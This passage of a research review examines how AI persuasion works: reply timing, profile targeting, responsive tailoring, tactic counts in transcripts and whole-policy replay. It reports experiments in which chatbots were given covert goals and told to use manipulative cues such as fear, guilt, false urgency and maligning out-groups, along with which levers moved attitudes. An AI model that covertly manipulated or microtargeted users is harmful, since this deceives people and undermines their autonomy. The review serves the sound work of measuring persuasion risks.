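where hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and R is the reward model's prediction. A list of facts might score well after someone asks for evidence and badly after someone describes a personal loss, so a system like this can learn *when* to use a tactic. But some replies are better at any moment, because they are clearer or contain more facts. Choosing those would also raise persuasion, without any skill at timing.

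Extra facts explain only a small part of the gain. The reward model added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation with the Llama models. At the earlier rate of 0.30 pp per claim, these would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain, or 15%. Even at 0.38 pp per claim, the top of that rate's interval, the total would be only 0.44 pp. The remaining 2 pp could come from timing, better-chosen facts, a more effective tone, or all of these.

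The contrast with fine-tuning makes timing seem more important. Fine-tuning the model to imitate persuasive conversations barely made it more persuasive, while choosing a reply for the conversation at hand helped a good deal. Perhaps imitating persuasive conversations is less useful than choosing what to say next. Alternatively, some of the conversations in the fine-tuning data ended in large shifts because the people were easy to persuade, so the model may have imitated messages that had little to do with the result. The reward model could partly allow for this because its input included what each person had written.

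The experiments did not include a reward model that scored each candidate response without seeing the conversation. If such a model raised persuasion nearly as much as one that saw the conversation, timing would explain little of the gain.

### Belief from one message to the next

Most persuasion experiments measure belief only before and after the conversation, so they can't show when it changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message from GPT-5.

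A clustering program divided 84 people into two groups by the path of their ratings. In one group of 44 people, ratings barely changed. The other 40 people shifted a lot in the AI's direction early in the conversation, then drifted partway back, and ended up on average about eleven times as far in that direction as the first group.

We would expect an early shift if opening messages produce most of the persuasive effect, and *Just the Facts* similarly found that one tailored message achieved about four-fifths of a dialogue's effect. But the early shift doesn't show that the order of the tactics mattered. The AI chose what to say first, so the opening message may have worked because of its content, its position or both. Some of the drift back may also be an artefact, because a program that groups people by large early movements will pick up some whose early ratings were too high by chance,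 and their later ratings will tend to fall. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questioning can change people's answers, perhaps by encouraging them to stick to what they said before.

A more direct approach is to switch tactics partway through. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with two methods. In both, the persuader admits that it might mislead and helps the listener work out whether the offer is still worth accepting. One method shows the calculation, and the other gives the same reasoning in everyday language. Over three rounds, starting with the calculation and then switching to everyday language was more successful than using the calculation throughout.

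The listener in this experiment was GPT-5 and the persuader was DeepSeek-V3.1, so the result may not hold for people. It also doesn't establish that order matters for GPT-5. Everyday language had a high success rate in all three rounds, so the switch may have helped only by replacing the weaker method with the stronger one. To show an order effect, the switch would also have to beat using everyday language throughout and using the same two methods in reverse order.

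### Persuasion that wears off

A quiz experiment gives better evidence that, in people, earlier messages change the effect of later ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired 354 people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another 354 with human persuaders who earned money for success. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one.

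On the first question, people followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human's. That lead shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 lost about 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' success stayed level.

People seem to have learned to distrust the AI. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but when it argued for correct ones the drop was only 0.45 points and not significant. Some people remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, which suggests that they noticed it was misleading them. After this happened, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

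People who catch an error may know more and so would have followed the AI less often anyway, but this explanation is less likely because the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). Claude's phrasing was also more repetitive than the humans', and people may have tired of it. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that component tests on people who have never met the persuader may overestimate a tactic's effect after the persuader has lost some of their trust.

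### How much has been shown in people?

The evidence for order effects is strongest for requests. Dozens of experiments show that an earlier step can change whether people agree to a later one, although the average effects are modest and the request is often for a small favour. For attitudes, the quiz suggests that trust can wear out, but none of these experiments tested whether a story works better before or after the facts by giving people the same story and facts in both orders.

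Researchers have tested combinations a little more, mostly combinations of training methods, prompts and styles. Of the studies covered here, only the one on warmth and personal analogies found a clear interaction between two features of the messages themselves, and it found no such interaction in people's decisions. None of the experiments compared facts alone, stories alone, both and neither in a live conversation. The lack of evidence for interactions between persuasive tactics is therefore little guide to how large they are.

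The effect of order is also hard to test. If an experimenter shuffled the AI's messages to Marta, the answer about charging hours might arrive before the question about her shifts, and the conversation would make no sense. A fair test needs messages that people can understand in either order, such as a self-contained fact and story. But order is least likely to matter when messages don't build on one another, so finding no order effect with them wouldn't rule one out for a policy that bases every message on the last reply.

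## How much comes from tailoring to the individual?

A policy that bases every message on the last reply tailors its case to one person. A campaign can also tailor a message to someone who hasn't said anything yet, using facts it already has about them. Researchers call both personalisation, but most of their experiments test only the second kind.

*Profile-based targeting* fits a message to facts the persuader knows in advance, such as age, party or personality. *Responsive tailoring* fits it to what the person says about the issue. Suppose a campaign's database lists Marta, the nurse in the invented exchange about a traffic charge, as a 45-year-old who votes for a left-wing party. An AI with that profile might open with the ambulances that now arrive sooner in another city. It would write much the same to any nurse of her age and party. It can tell her that she would pay nothing only after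 she mentions her night shifts. It would have to tell a nurse on day shifts something else.

If the database contained Marta's rota, a targeted message could make the same point about her shifts. The two kinds of tailoring therefore differ in when and how the persuader learns about the person, but may produce identical sentences.

A static test can easily include profile-based targeting. With three age groups and three parties, an experimenter can write nine versions of a text and send each person the matching one, or have a model write a version for every profile. Responsive tailoring depends on what participants say during the experiment, so a text written beforehand usually can't include it. An exception is a test that first collects people's reasons and then answers them in a single message, like the one Costello and colleagues compared with a dialogue.

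An AI can also use a profile to tailor different aspects of a message. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separates adapting an AI's style to someone's personality from adapting its arguments to their demographics and values. Yazan and colleagues describe an older scheme that distinguishes matching the content to a person from merely signalling that the message is for them. They added analogies about people's jobs and hobbies but left the arguments unchanged, so their results are a poor guide to how persuasive better-chosen arguments could be.

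### A targeted message compared with what?

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested adverts and political appeals that early versions of ChatGPT wrote for people with particular traits, such as extraversion or a strong concern for fairness. Of the 33 effects tested, with a total of 1,788 participants, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

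Most of these tests compared a message that matched the reader with one meant for a different sort of person. The matched message could do better because the match helped or because the mismatch put people off, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. Their last study compared personalised adverts with generic ones. People who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points more effective on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of sneakers, neither difference was significant.

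In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages that were tailored to the reader's real attributes, to false attributes, or not at all. Among the 8,587 participants, the accurately targeted messages moved attitudes by 4.83 percentage points (pp), the falsely targeted ones by 3.12 pp and the generic ones by 6.20 pp. Accurate targeting therefore appeared 1.7 pp more persuasive than false targeting and 1.4 pp less persuasive than generic messages, although chance could explain either difference.

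On support for NATO, matched messages moved people by 5.62 pp, significantly more than mismatched messages (0.96 pp) but significantly less than generic ones (8.37 pp). A researcher who had compared only matched and mismatched messages would have concluded that targeting clearly worked, when it actually made the messages less persuasive.

The same choice affects the results of *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which matched political adverts to readers' personalities. The paper simulated how many of 100,000 readers would cross the midpoint of a scale of perceived persuasiveness. Going from a typical mismatch to none moved 2,490 more people across it, while going from the worst match to the best moved 11,405 more. Warnings don't seem to remove the advantage of matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate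 persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that personality-matched adverts remained more persuasive.

Besides using different comparison groups, the early studies gave the AI different information about people and measured different outcomes. Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that demographics are too crude a basis for targeting, and that richer psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that demographics are what real campaigns have, and that their own experiment measured changes in attitude, which several of the rival studies had not. They also denied having concluded that personalisation can't work. Personality may well better predict which adverts people enjoy, but people can call an advert persuasive without changing their minds.

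*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025), which also compared single messages with conversations, found a similar null result for targeting. GPT-4 wrote messages about immigration or schools, either with no information about the recipient or with the recipient's answers to questions on matters such as religion, income, occupation and party. The targeted and generic messages had about the same effect, and the experiments could detect a difference of roughly 1.5 to 2 pp.

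### Does a profile help an AI that can already talk to you?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of targeting. In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured agreement on a five-point scale and estimated the odds that a participant ended closer to the opponent's side.

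GPT-4 with the profile raised those odds by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) relative to a human opponent without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information. GPT-4 without the profile raised the odds by 21.9% relative to the same opponent, which was not significant, so adding the profile raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (1.812/1.219).

The paper originally reported that this increase was significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, corrected a calculation error, which changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. GPT-4 did better with personal data in these debates, but the experiment no longer establishes that the data were the reason.

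The debate format may have favoured targeting. GPT-4 had three turns and could write only one or two sentences in each, so it had to choose its points well. An AI that can make dozens of claims has less need to predict which one will work. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both message length and the use of a profile.

Hackenburg and colleagues have by far the most precise estimate. In their 2025 experiments, they gave the AI personal information in three ways:

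- In the first study, they added the person's initial rating, and the person's written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- In the second and third, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose among draft replies.

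Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people. The gain did not exceed 1 point for any method in any study.

However, everyone in this comparison talked with the AI, and the version without personal information still read and answered each reply. The 0.43 pp is therefore the added effect of giving personal information in advance to an AI that can also learn about people by talking to them. The methods also don't isolate the effect of profile-based targeting, because they all included people's own explanations of their views. If Marta had written "one more tax" before the chat, the personalised AI could have answered that in its first message, and the ordinary one in its second.

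*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also added profiles to live conversations. In China, 813 people discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on the language model DeepSeek. A generic version of the chatbot had no information about the person. The other versions had the person's demographics, their view of the food's risks, or both. Only the version with both did significantly better than the generic one, by 0.193 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.031).

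Xi and colleagues' estimates don't really support their conclusion that demographics and beliefs about risk help only in combination. Demographics alone added 0.060 points, beliefs about risk alone added 0.107, and the combination added about the sum of the two, 0.167. The study may have been too small to detect the separate effects. The combined profile helped people who saw less risk more than the rest (0.263 versus 0.157 points), but chance could easily produce that difference.

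| Setting | What the AI knew | Format | Gain over the same AI without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert for a trip to Rome | One personality trait | Static | +0.43 on a 1–7 rating of the advert |
| Political messages of 200 words | Up to ten demographic and political facts | Static | −1.4 pp, not significant |
| Messages on immigration and schools | Demographics and political views | Static | No clear difference |
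| Ten-minute debates | Six demographic facts | Dialogue | +49% in odds, not significant |
| Chats about British politics | Initial rating and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Dialogue | +0.43 pp |
| Chats about modified food | Demographics and risk perceptions | Dialogue | +0.19 on a 1–7 attitude scale (about 3 points in 100) |

The results on attitudes conflict less than they seem to, and a small benefit from profiles is a reasonable reading of all five. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain of half a percentage point. Such a gain would also fit the 200-word messages, where the p-value of 0.226 implies an interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 pp, and the Chinese chatbot, where the interval runs from about 0.3 to 6 points in 100. The interval for the debates includes zero, but the debates and the Chinese study are also consistent with a larger benefit.

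### Who has tested responsive tailoring?

None of the experiments covered here varies responsive tailoring while holding the quality of the content fixed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that factual corrections often fail because they lack depth and personalisation. But an AI dialogue usually supplies both, so its success can't show which of them matters.

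The Chinese study doesn't measure the effect of responsiveness, because the chatbot responded to people's concerns in all four groups. Everyone began by telling it what worried them about modified food, and it answered those worries. Only the profile varied between groups.

Argyle and colleagues tested a chatbot that responded to people but was supposed to supply no arguments. It used *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method that uses questions and reflections to help people find their own reasons for changing. This chatbot was often the least persuasive of the four AI treatments, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Attentive listening doesn't seem to be enough by itself, at least over six turns. The study doesn't show whether listening helps an AI choose which facts to present, because this chatbot had none to choose from.

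*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying adaptation within a conversation. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model also received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state from them and adapt its tone. People learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

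Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when sensing was on (0.06 to 1.07). That is nearly 10 points on a 0–100 scale, far more than the effect of any profile, but the interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

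The experiment also can't show that the chatbot succeeded by reading people correctly. Turning on the sensing changed the model's instructions as well as its data, and its style changed too. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% without, and the conversations were slightly shorter. A more assertive chatbot might have done as well without a sensor. The topics also differed between conditions, because each person discussed a different opinion each time.

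In a pilot test by Wei and colleagues, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The signals and the instruction clearly interact in what the model writes, but the main experiment always switched them together, so it can't separate their effects. A better control would keep the instruction and give the model someone else's heart rate, so that the style stayed similar and only the fit to the person disappeared. Yoked replay applies the same idea to words by showing one person the conversation an AI had with another.

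Ratings and attitudes also diverged after people learned about the sensing. Its advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, while the attitude results showed no clear change. The conversations after disclosure always came last, so the order may explain the drop. One participant told the interviewer that the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but hadn't changed their mind.

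Even a clear success with heart rates would be weak evidence about the kind of tailoring Marta received. Her pulse might show that the traffic charge upsets her, but not that she works nights.

### Does weak targeting mean that adaptation is weak?

It is tempting to argue that if targeting adds only 0.43 pp, a policy's adaptation can't add much either, and a static test loses little by leaving it out. To see what this argument assumes, let Z be whatever the persuader knows about a person, and Y(a) the change in attitude after message a. For a single message, the gain from adapting to Z is

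G(Z) = E[ max over a of E[Y(a) | Z] ] − max over a of E[Y(a)].

Experiments with static messages estimate the persuasive gain available from tailoring to a person's profile, or as much of it as the AI achieves. Experiments that add a profile to a live conversation estimate how much the profile adds when the AI can also use the person's replies. Neither kind of experiment measures the value of responsive tailoring, which is the gain from using the replies alone.

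In the earlier worked example, a diagnostic question always reveals whether someone responds to facts or to a story, while a profile predicts this correctly for three people in four.

| Effect, in pp | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Without the question | 4 | 7 |
| With the question | 10 | 10 |

The profile adds 3 points in a static test but nothing in a live conversation, where the AI has already learned what it needs from the person's replies. Tailoring to those replies still adds 6 points. The better an AI is at learning from replies, the less a profile will add. We would therefore expect a small gain from personal information, such as the 0.43 pp, both from a policy that adapts very well and from one with nothing to gain from adapting.

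The static experiments are harder to dismiss because the profile didn't help even though there was no conversation to make it redundant. The simplest explanation is that people don't differ in which message persuades them most. If so, G(X) and G(L) are both zero, and we can infer weak adaptation from weak targeting, at least for choosing which argument to send. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages tend to move different demographic groups in broadly similar ways.

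But similar groups can contain very different people. Nurses as a group may react to the charging hours just as teachers do, while day-shift and night-shift nurses react in opposite ways. A person's reply is then valuable for tailoring the message, even though their profile is useless. Conspiracy beliefs may be more like this, since the static fact lists did worst on the theories that people had put in their own words.

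GPT-4 may also have used the profiles badly. G(X) can't be negative, yet the targeted messages did significantly worse than the generic ones on NATO and on sanctions against China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may misjudge what a group believes, or write for a stereotype of it. When a person states an objection, the AI doesn't have to guess it.

The inference is weakest for conversations of several turns, because the AI can do more than choose the best opening argument for a type of person. Marta raised her sister's flower stall only after the AI had addressed her own shifts. An AI that responds to her replies can answer an objection it has just provoked, correct a misunderstanding or drop a point she has already accepted, using information that no profile compiled beforehand could contain.

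Argyle and colleagues tested static messages with and without a profile of the recipient, but both of their persuasive chatbots had people's background information. Because they didn't test a conversation without a profile, their results can't show whether talking to people makes a profile unnecessary.

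## Can tactics counted in transcripts explain a policy's success?

Every experiment with a live persuader produces transcripts and a record of how much each person's position changed. Labelling the tactics in those transcripts and checking which ones accompany larger changes is much cheaper than running a new experiment for each tactic, and it leaves the policy intact. However, the policy selected the tactics each person encountered, rather than the researcher assigning them.

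### From conversations to numbers

A researcher first chooses a list of tactics and a unit of text to label. *Spontaneous Persuasion* labelled whole messages with 40 techniques. Two experts labelled 53 messages by hand, and the researchers checked a language model against those labels before using it to label the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.85 over all labels but 0.60 when every technique had equal weight, so they probably agreed less about the rare ones. The model found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI messages, so whether a message contains any technique at all can't explain why some conversations persuade people and others don't.

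*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* drew its list of persuasion strategies from the transcripts. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to compare conversations from different models and prompts and propose reasons why some persuaded better, then merged those reasons into ten strategies. They then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy and related each rating to the change in people's attitudes, measured on a five-point scale.

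An extra point for urging people to take action was associated with 0.38 points more attitude change (95% interval 0.34 to 0.42), and an extra point for challenging or rebutting the person with 0.33 points less. Named sources and numbers made almost no difference (0.01). Taken at face value, these results suggest that a campaigner should tell the AI to urge action, avoid rebuttals and not bother with statistics.

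### How a useful tactic can look harmful

Suppose an AI talks with 100 receptive people and 100 resistant ones (all numbers here are invented). Without an appeal to guilt, the receptive people move 12 points and the resistant people move 2. The appeal adds 2 points for everyone, but the AI uses it mostly on the resistant people.

| | Receptive people | Resistant people | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
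| AI appeals to guilt | 20 people, 14 points | 80 people, 4 points | 6 |
| AI does not | 80 people, 12 points | 20 people, 2 points | 10 |

The transcripts would show 4 points less persuasion in conversations with a guilt appeal, even though the appeal added 2 points for everyone who received it. If the AI had instead used the appeal only on receptive people, the averages would be 12 with it and 4 without, and the 2-point benefit would look like 8.

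Rebuttals and calls to action are likely to be affected by this bias. An AI has something to rebut only when a person disagrees, and it would naturally suggest phoning a politician after the person has come to agree. The benchmarking paper's estimates hardly changed when the comparison was limited to conversations with the same model and prompt. This makes it unlikely that the estimates merely reflect more persuasive models urging action more often. But it doesn't remove the bias in the table, which comes from differences between people who talk with the same model under the same prompt.

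How strongly AI systems choose tactics this way is uncertain. *Spontaneous Persuasion* tested models with 15 styles of user reply, including argumentative ones, and found much the same overall mix of techniques for all of them. There were exceptions, such as evidence becoming 11.8 percentage points more common after factual questions. But the users were simulated, and most of the analysis covered models that had not been instructed to persuade. A model that is trying to persuade someone has more reason to change tactics when they resist.

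In principle, a researcher could remove the bias by comparing people whose conversations had been identical up to that point, because only randomness in the model's choice of words would then determine who received the guilt appeal. But conversations rarely stay identical for long, so the researcher has to summarise them, and any resistance the summary misses will still bias the result. Adjusting for attitudes before the chat isn't enough, because much of the resistance appears only once the AI starts arguing.

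Some analyses are also biased because they look only at successes. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined how an AI's strategies related to changes in people's stance, but concentrated on participants who changed their opinion. Encouraging people to consider real organisations or sources had the highest rate of stance change, at 83%, compared with 50% for logical appeals. Because such a ranking leaves out people who weren't persuaded, a strategy that put off nine people in ten could still do well in it.

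### More manipulation, similar results

Randomly assigning the AI's instructions avoids part of the problem, because resistant people are then equally likely to meet each version. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did this in nine experiments on public policy, investment funds and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. Gemini's instructions were either to use manipulative cues or not to deceive or invent information.

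A language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 8.8% of responses from the version given only a goal and in 30.3% of those from the version told to manipulate.

| Public policy | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
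| People whose existing view grew much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| People who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who gave up part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The cues more than tripled, but no outcome differed significantly between the two AI versions. A moderate benefit is still possible. For the petition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +5.5 percentage points.

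The instruction to manipulate did make a difference on the other topics. The share of people whose preference for an investment grew much stronger rose from 42% to 49%, and the share who switched to the other health supplement rose from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the labelling, so nobody knows how much manipulation accompanied these gains. The health gain may have come from improving a dull conversation more than from manipulation, since people in that group rated the AI as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful (3.2 against 2.7).

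Akbulut and colleagues also correlated the cues in each conversation with its outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These results are exploratory, and the researchers revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. They also didn't correct for the number of correlations. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be up to 32 correlations, and even if no cue mattered, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold.

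The correlations also have the same weakness as the invented guilt appeal, because randomising the instruction doesn't randomise the cues within each version. The AI may have tried fear and guilt on people who weren't changing their minds, and blamed an out-group when talking with people who already disliked that group. When simulated people replaced real ones, cue rates rose to 22.3% and 64.5%, which the researchers attribute to differences in how real and simulated people converse. If they are right, the number of cues depends partly on who the AI is talking to.

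Labelling errors may also have weakened the correlations. The language model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set with many borderline cases. Random errors usually pull a correlation towards zero, so a cue that contributes to a policy's success can appear unrelated to it.

The study also had a practical purpose. If cues reliably predicted success, a developer could estimate how dangerous a model is by counting them before release, without experimenting on people. In the policy conversations, a developer relying on that count would have expected a much bigger difference between the two versions than people's responses showed.

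### What else comes with the label

Even if researchers assigned every message at random, the effect attributed to a labeled tactic could come from something else in the text. Suppose ten of an experimenter's 20 messages cite evidence. Eight of those ten also answer the reader's main objection, but only two of the other ten do. If answering the objection moves people by 5 points and citing evidence has no effect, the messages with evidence will move people by 4 points on average and the others by 1. Citing evidence will therefore seem to add 3 points.

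Random assignment makes the readers of the two kinds of message comparable, but not the messages themselves. Fong and Grimmer (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call features such as evidence *latent treatments*, because they are part of a text and the experimenter can't assign them separately. They show that randomising texts is not enough to identify the effect of one such feature, since unmeasured features may occur alongside it. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), the labels give the right answer only if any unlabelled feature that affects readers is unrelated to the labelled ones.

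When one feature of a language model's writing changes, others tend to change too. In *Just the Facts*, a model told to inform instead of persuade made more claims and wrote less warmly. The position a model has to defend can also affect its tactics. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) labelled conversations for 14 features and found that the AI's strategies varied with whether its assigned position was true. A tactic that an AI uses mostly to defend false answers may look weak only because false answers are harder to defend.

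Adding more labels helps, but only with features somebody has thought of. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, suggest having a language model generate the texts. The analyst can then use the model's internal representation of each text to help separate the feature under study from the text's other features. This method suits single messages better than conversations, where the person's replies also shape what the AI writes next.

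### Counting claims instead of tactics

The most impressive correlation so far is between persuasive effect and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, which is a quantity rather than a kind of tactic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages of both in 13 human and AI conditions from their debating experiments. On a logarithmic scale, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90).

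The experimenters assigned people to persuaders at random, so these averages largely avoid the bias from resistant listeners. But an AI that makes more claims than a debater also writes faster, writes more and may know more about the subject. Thirteen averages are too few to separate all of these differences, and anything that rises with the number of claims would fit the averages nearly as well. Length alone probably isn't the explanation, because claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were when the researchers included both in the analysis. The test in which the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's messages is better evidence because they changed the AI's output themselves, though they didn't change only its claims.

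The R² of 0.89 describes only how well claims explain differences between persuaders' averages. Each average covers hundreds of conversations, so most of the differences between individuals cancel out. Suppose the averages typically differ by 3 points, while people who met the same persuader differ by 20 (both figures are standard deviations). Predicting every average perfectly would then explain only about 2% of the variation between people, because 3²/(3² + 20²) ≈ 0.02. Claims could therefore be the main reason one persuader beats another and still explain little about why Marta, the nurse in the invented exchange, changed her mind when her neighbour didn't.

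Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed individual conversations and found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders after accounting for the number of claims. The estimated difference was −0.9 percentage points (interval −3.0 to 1.1) without the slowed-down AI and +1.4 (−0.1 to 3.0) with it. This fits the idea that claims explain the AI's lead. But the bias from listeners may affect this result too, because someone who is interested and keeps asking questions will hear more claims and may be easier to persuade.

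The number of *accurate* claims predicted the 13 averages less well (R² = 0.75). The researchers take this as a sign that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. With only 13 points, one or two unusual conditions could produce that difference, but accurate and inaccurate claims also had similar associations with persuasion across individual conversations, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

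### Can one tactic replace another?

Explaining a policy's success by counting tactics assumes that the success depends on particular tactics, but the policy might instead use whatever the situation allows. Costello and colleagues had a good opportunity to study this when their AI argued against conspiracy theories after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the gunman who shot Trump, so the AI had few facts to work with.

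The researchers had GPT-4o label every sentence the AI wrote with any of seven strategies. On a sample of 300 sentences, its labels agreed reasonably well with the majority of about ten human coders (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1). They then compared the conversations with earlier ones about long-established conspiracy theories.

In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that used facts or reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the older conversations. The AI more often urged caution about unknowns (up 7.2 points), pointed to credible sources (up 6.2) and asked questions that invited reflection (up 5.2). More was known about Kirk's killer, and the mix of tactics in those conversations was close to that of the older ones, except that the AI put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do (up 7.4). Both sets of conversations lowered belief by about 7 points.

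Caution and questions may have persuaded people where facts normally would, but there are other possible explanations. The three sets of conversations also used different models, and the researchers suggest that beliefs about a recent event may not have hardened yet, so a weaker case could have been enough. The labels also make the change in tactics look larger than it was. Pointing out that there is no evidence for a plot counts as "facts and reasoning", while warning that missing information doesn't prove a cover-up counts as caution, although the arguments are closely related. Costello and colleagues recommend assigning the strategies at random to find out which ones work.

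Substitution would also explain some results that seem to conflict. Suppose an AI gives half its listeners evidence and urges the other half to be cautious, and either approach moves people by 7 points. The transcripts would then show no correlation between evidence and persuasion, yet an AI barred from both approaches would persuade nobody. This could be why sources and numbers did not correlate with attitude change in the benchmarking study, even though banning facts and reasoning in *Just the Facts* removed about three-quarters of the effect. The manipulative cues in the DeepMind study may likewise have replaced ordinary arguments that worked about as well.

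There are limits to how far one tactic can replace another, since stories and empathy made up for little of the loss under that ban. Human persuaders may have been freer to swap tactics. In 71% of the human conversations in the debating experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts. The AI beat these persuaders by 6.0 points, which is within the range of 4 to 8 points by which it beat the various groups of people overall. So their choice of approach seems to have mattered little, although they may have made as many factual claims as the other persuaders without seeing themselves as relying on facts.

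An explanation drawn from one policy's transcripts can also fail for another policy. In the quiz experiment with Claude, emphatic words such as "completely" and "absolutely" accounted for part of the AI's lead over human persuaders. In the debating experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won.

If tactics can replace one another, any fixed list will leave out tactics the policy would use in situations the list's makers haven't seen. The earlier list of strategies for debunking conspiracy theories had six entries, none of which was caution about unknowns. Costello and colleagues added that strategy because they expected an AI with few facts to need it. A safeguard that blocked only the original six would not have blocked it.

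## How can a whole policy be replayed on people?

Since an AI can swap one tactic for another, the most direct way to measure how persuasive it is may be to run the whole policy on new people rather than test a list of tactics. This *whole-policy replay* also measures the policy's total effect, which researchers need to know to work out what share of it remains when the tactics are tested separately.

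### Four forms of replay

In a *live* replay, researchers freeze everything that determines the AI's messages, including the model version, its instructions, the randomness in its word choice and any second program that picks among draft replies. They randomly assign new people to talk with the AI or to join a control group. The conversations will differ from earlier ones because people write different things, but the rule that produces the AI's messages stays the same.

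*Yoked replay* is adapted from experiments on learning in which one subject's behaviour determines what both it and a partner receive. To test persuasion, researchers would pair people with similar initial attitudes, randomly choose one of each pair to talk with the AI, and show the other the resulting conversation. The person paired with Marta, the nurse in the invented exchange about a traffic charge, would read the whole conversation, including her complaint about "one more tax" and the AI's question about her week.

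A *fixed script* keeps only the AI's side of a recorded conversation. A new person types replies, but the AI's next message is the same whatever they write. Someone who received Marta's script might tell the AI that he drives to work at eight in the morning, and then read that he would pay nothing because he works nights.

Researchers can also study a policy, write a simple rule that imitates it, and test this *distilled rule* on people. For the traffic charge, the rule might be to ask about the person's week, answer the first cost they mention with one fact, and propose a trial if they hesitate.

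| Form | Content | Order | Response to the person | Taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live policy | Kept, in new words | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Yoked transcript | Kept exactly | Kept | Lost, since the AI answers someone else | Lost, since the person only reads |
| Fixed script | The AI's messages only | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Distilled rule | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept only for what the rule tracks | Kept |

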